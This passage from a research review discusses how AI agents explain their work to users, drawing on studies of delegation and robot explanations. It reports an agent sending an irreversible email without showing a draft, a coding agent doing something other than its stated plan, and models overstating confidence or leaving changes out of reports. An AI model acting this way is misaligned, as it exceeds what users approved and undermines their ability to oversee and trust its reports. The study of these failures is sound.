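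Petridis and colleagues asked each professional to write instructions for a long project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. For the colleague, the professionals described the purpose and left room to explore, which the researchers compare to handing over a compass. For the AI, they wrote "railway tracks" of detailed steps, definitions and compulsory check-ins. They believed that an AI takes instructions literally and misses their intent, and that it will "steamroll" ahead unless told to stop. They also thought it could absorb almost unlimited background material.

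This study didn't run an agent, so it shows what people believed but not whether they were right. Participants drew on experience with earlier agents, and a user's mental model can become outdated as the software improves. Someone who still spells out each step for an agent that no longer needs it wastes time and may prevent the agent from finding a better approach.

One participant told the AI to check in at least once a day with the most interesting things it had learned, anything it was stuck on, what it would do tomorrow and whether its thinking had changed. In this report's terms, that combines history, circumstances, next steps and changes in belief, so a single explanation style would not have satisfied this person.

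Participants wanted an ideal AI to question unclear goals before starting. Petridis and colleagues propose that agents produce rough drafts, do a quick trial run of the whole task, and check in at milestones or when something is ambiguous. A rough draft can reveal a misunderstanding that the user would miss in a fluent plan, because the user sees an example of the result rather than a description of what the agent will do.

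In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched twenty students give five tasks to OpenClaw, a real agent that can run commands, edit files and send email. The students rated the agent after each task, and the table gives their average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
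| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing a draft, and all 20 students objected to this in their comments. One had told it to send the email but still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, meaning that a user regrets what the agent did without permission even if it did the job well.

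They argue that students withdrew trust because the email was irreversible and another person would see it, not because the stakes were high. The assignment check had higher stakes but did not lower trust in the same way, although the agent only identified the file to submit and left the final decision to the student. The email also received the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may reflect a poorer result. Quality is less likely to explain why students wanted the agent to ask for approval, because few wanted it to ask before making the schedule, which had the second-lowest success rating.

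The students' comments also show why the timing of an explanation matters. OpenClaw already displayed its actions and reasoning in the chat window, yet 15 of the 20 students wanted better previews. An explanation of why an agent sent an email comes too late for a user who would have stopped it. When an action is irreversible, users need to see the plan, or preferably the draft itself, while they can still stop it.

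No student used a version with previews, so the experiment can't show how much previews would help. A visible plan can also create misplaced trust. Pochampally and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues, which found that people can easily misjudge language-model agents whose plans seem plausible but contain subtle errors. The coding agent's plan to "fix the date code" would have reassured its user, but the agent then did something else.

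### Which findings from robots carry over?

People diagnosed a robot's failure better when the robot named the circumstance that caused it than when it named only the failed step. The same should be true of software. Adding "because the database password had expired" to "I could not run the tests" tells the user what to fix. But in the robot experiments, the researchers knew the cause and usually wrote the explanation themselves. A language model that doesn't know the cause can still state one, and the user may not be able to tell that it is a guess.

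Robb and colleagues found that users had misplaced confidence when a robot recounted only its history, and this probably carries over to language models. Reports on long tasks are mostly history, and a long list of completed steps could make a user too sure that the work is sound. Telling users how the system works may not protect them, as Rismani and colleagues found with their writing assistant.

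The faulty robot scout, whose stated confidence helped people reject its wrong verdicts, is a more hopeful precedent. But the scout's software calculated that confidence from sensor readings, and a language model may write a figure without calculating it. Palod and colleagues cite research showing that the confidence language models state is often too high, especially on specialised subjects. Developers could check whether an agent's stated confidence predicts its success on past tasks before showing it to users.

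Robot users slightly preferred explanations that cite the agent's beliefs to ones that cite its goals, but this preference is untested for language models that write their own explanations. Users normally set the agent's main goal, so repeating it should help as little as it did with the kitchen robot. However, an agent that works for several hours also sets many smaller goals that its user never sees. An explanation such as "I am rewriting the login page so that the tests will run" could alert the user to work she did not ask for.

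Findings about explanation length are the hardest to apply to language-model agents. The explanations in the robot experiments covered a single action or a short route, whereas an agent may take thousands of steps and has to leave most of them out of its explanation. If the language model selects which steps to include, it may omit the one that matters most. Eight of the 20 students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved a schedule as a file, and one complained that it "failed to mention" this. A separate program that lists every file the agent changes would be a safer source, since it doesn't depend on the model's account.

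None of the studies of agents described here varied whether the agent reported its goals, its steps or its reasons. A suitable experiment would give people the same finished work, some of it with planted flaws, and reports that differ only in style. Some of the stated reasons would have to be false, as some will be in practice. The researchers would then record which work people accepted, what they checked first, and whether they could predict what the agent would do on the next task.
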